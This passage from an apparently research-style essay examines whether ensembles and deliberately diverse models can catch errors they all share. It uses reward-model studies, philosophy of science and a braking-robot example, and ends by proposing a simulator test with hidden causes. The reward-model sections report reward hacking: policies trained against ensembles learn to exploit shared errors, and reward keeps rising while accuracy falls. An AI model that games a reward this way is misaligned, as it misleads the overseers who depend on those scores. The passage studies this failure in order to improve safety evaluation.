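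In the thesis's language modelling experiments, networks trained on simple stories were tested on an encyclopedia in simple English, and no method clearly beat random ensembles. The second method made the networks' internal representations differ without changing their predictions much. Methods that acted directly on the predictions didn't help either. The thesis suggests that its methods can't distinguish correct differences in prediction from wrong ones.

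### Ensembles whose members share errors

Models that share most of their parts may hardly differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* describes how small heads attached to one frozen network can drift towards the same answers, because they receive the same features, labels and objective. In one test with satellite photographs, the system used a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. Training the heads to disagree on blurred images cut the share of unfamiliar images it accepted from 22.3% to 14.8%. With a different network the share fell only from 34.3% to 32.0%, and in some other tests it rose.

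Separately trained models can share errors too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this in reward models for chatbots and summarising programs. For each task they pretrained a network five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time.

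Summaries selected by a single reward model were better than the original system's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. Combining five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and combining five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

The ensembles still failed when language models trained against them for long enough. In one case, about half of a chatbot's answers came to contain lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers did, whether people had preferred or rejected them. This gave no obvious reason to reward lists, so a reward model that didn't favor them could probably have fitted the data about as well. But training against three of the five members separately produced just as many lists, and combining them didn't prevent the problem. In other cases, summaries doubled in length or left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues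 explain that training moves the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

More judges may not solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026) later proved, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares. If three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 9, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three overrate it. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as checking the answer to a maths problem, can show which is true.

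They also calculate what correlated judges are worth. If the errors are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, *J* judges reduce the error as much as

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness during training. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell.

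### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a similar worry about science in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors, which works only if the theories they consider include the true one. Stanford argued that history gives little reason to expect this. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and later scientists have replaced it with one that fit the old evidence equally well but that nobody had thought of at the time.

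One of Stanford's examples is Darwin's theory that every part of the body sheds particles that carry its traits to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the possibility that parents and children resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

Some philosophers reply that past failures are a poor guide, because science now has far more people and better methods. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may discourage unusual ideas. Language models have a similar problem, because they draw on the same writing and tend to make the same mistakes.

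Others, including Anjan Chakravartty, argue that scientists can be right about parts of the world even when their theories are wrong as a whole. This reply suits the robot well. If the floor is slippery because it is wet, B is wrong about the cause, but using it still saves the door. Whenever A wrongly predicts a safe stop, any rival that predicts a crash is right about that stop, whatever its reason. But a rival that predicts a crash everywhere would also be right about that stop, so the robot needs other grounds for taking a rival seriously.

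In a third reply, Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued in 2015 that a long failure to find alternatives can itself be evidence for a theory, because it suggests that few exist. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an alternative if there was one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that late braking is dangerous for some reason that A leaves out, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 2.4% if the search would detect such a danger 90% of the time, but only to 18% if it would detect it 10% of the time.

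### When the truth is outside the hypothesis class

The guarantees for Rejectron, ARMOR and the α rule assume that the truth is in the hypothesis class. Even Rejectron's weaker guarantee for noisy data needs a classifier that makes few errors on both old and new inputs, and confirming that such a classifier exists requires labels for the new inputs.

Bengio and colleagues' α rule can become less safe as data accumulate. Suppose another robot's brakes slip on 25% of stops, but it considers only two theories, that they slip 10% of the time or 50%. It gives the theories equal weight at first, and α is 0.0005. Both theories start on the list, so the rule uses the more cautious figure, 50%. After 200 stops with 50 slips, the 10% theory is about 2,200 times as probable as the other. The 50% theory drops off the list, and the rule puts the risk at 10%, well below the true 25%. The rule's guarantee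 does not apply here because neither theory is true.

The robot could catch this mistake by comparing the 10% theory's prediction with its records. The theory predicts about 20 slips in 200 stops, and the observed 50 is seven standard deviations higher, so the robot could conclude that neither theory is right. The same check doesn't help on the shiny floor, because A fits all 200 stops on matt floors. If no model in the class can represent grip, nothing in those records shows that such a model is missing.

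Designers could reserve some weight for the possibility that every model is wrong. But this possibility makes no specific predictions, so Bayes' rule can't update its weight, and the designers would have to decide separately when it should stop the robot. The robot could act on this possibility by asking a mentor about every new kind of floor.

### Finding the right model and noticing doubt

A robot that has to cross the shiny floor needs to know how far it will slide, while one that can wait needs only a warning that its prediction may be wrong. Benoit and colleagues measured whether the methods find the right model, but their square example also shows what kind of warning each method would give if the system stopped whenever its two models disagreed.

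| Method and spurious ratio | Second model | First model's errors that trigger a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, 0 | Correct | All | None |
| D-BAT, 0.5 | Reverses every answer | All | Whenever the first model is right |
| DivDis, 0 | Wrong half the time | Half | None |
| DivDis, 0.5 | Correct | All | None |

D-BAT misses no errors at either ratio, even when its second model is useless as a predictor. DivDis at a ratio of 0 is more dangerous, because its two models give the same wrong answer on half the points. None of the seven models for the four floors predicts them well, but three of them predict a crash on each floor, so a robot that stopped at any disagreement would never hit a door.

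Disagreement between models can also remain a useful warning when they share much of their error. *Wrong Together* (2026) examines language models that stand in for survey respondents. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancels when one country's result is subtracted from another's. Disagreement separated valid from invalid comparisons between countries with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.16 lower for absolute levels, where the constant error remains.

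The evidence therefore casts more doubt on whether an AI can find the right model than on whether it can notice that it is uncertain. The exception is when a process searches for cases on which all the models agree. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often disagreed on ordinary outputs, but training found answers that they all overrated. A planner searches in much the same way, so it may find plans that all its world models overrate.

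### A test with hidden causes

We still lack a figure for how often a search for rivals finds a danger that its users don't know about, but researchers could measure this in a simulator. One team would choose a hidden cause, such as polish, a slope or a worn tyre, and keep it constant in the recorded data. A second team, which didn't know the cause, would use each method to build rivals from those data and from unlabelled footage of the new conditions. It would also train a plain ensemble for comparison.

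The researchers would first run plans chosen without reference to the rivals and count how many of the harmful ones at least one rival had predicted to be harmful. Then they would have a planner search for plans that every rival predicted would be safe, and count how many caused harm. They would also test whether any rival predicted stopping distances correctly once the hidden cause varied, to learn whether the method had found the right model or only given a reason for doubt. Some hidden changes should be harmless, such as new wall colours, to measure false alarms. Others should be impossible for the models to represent.

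If a method catches most hidden dangers even after the planner's search, and raises few false alarms, then finding no danger with it would be good evidence that a plan is safe. If it does no better than the plain ensemble, generating rivals deliberately isn't worth the extra effort for this purpose. The test would need many hidden causes. Catching all of 60 would show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than about 5% of causes like these, and lowering that limit to 1% would require catching all of about 300.

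Language models would need a harder version, because their training data covers polished floors and worn tyres. The simulator could follow invented physical laws, or the researchers could use real accidents whose causes investigators identified only after the model's training ended.
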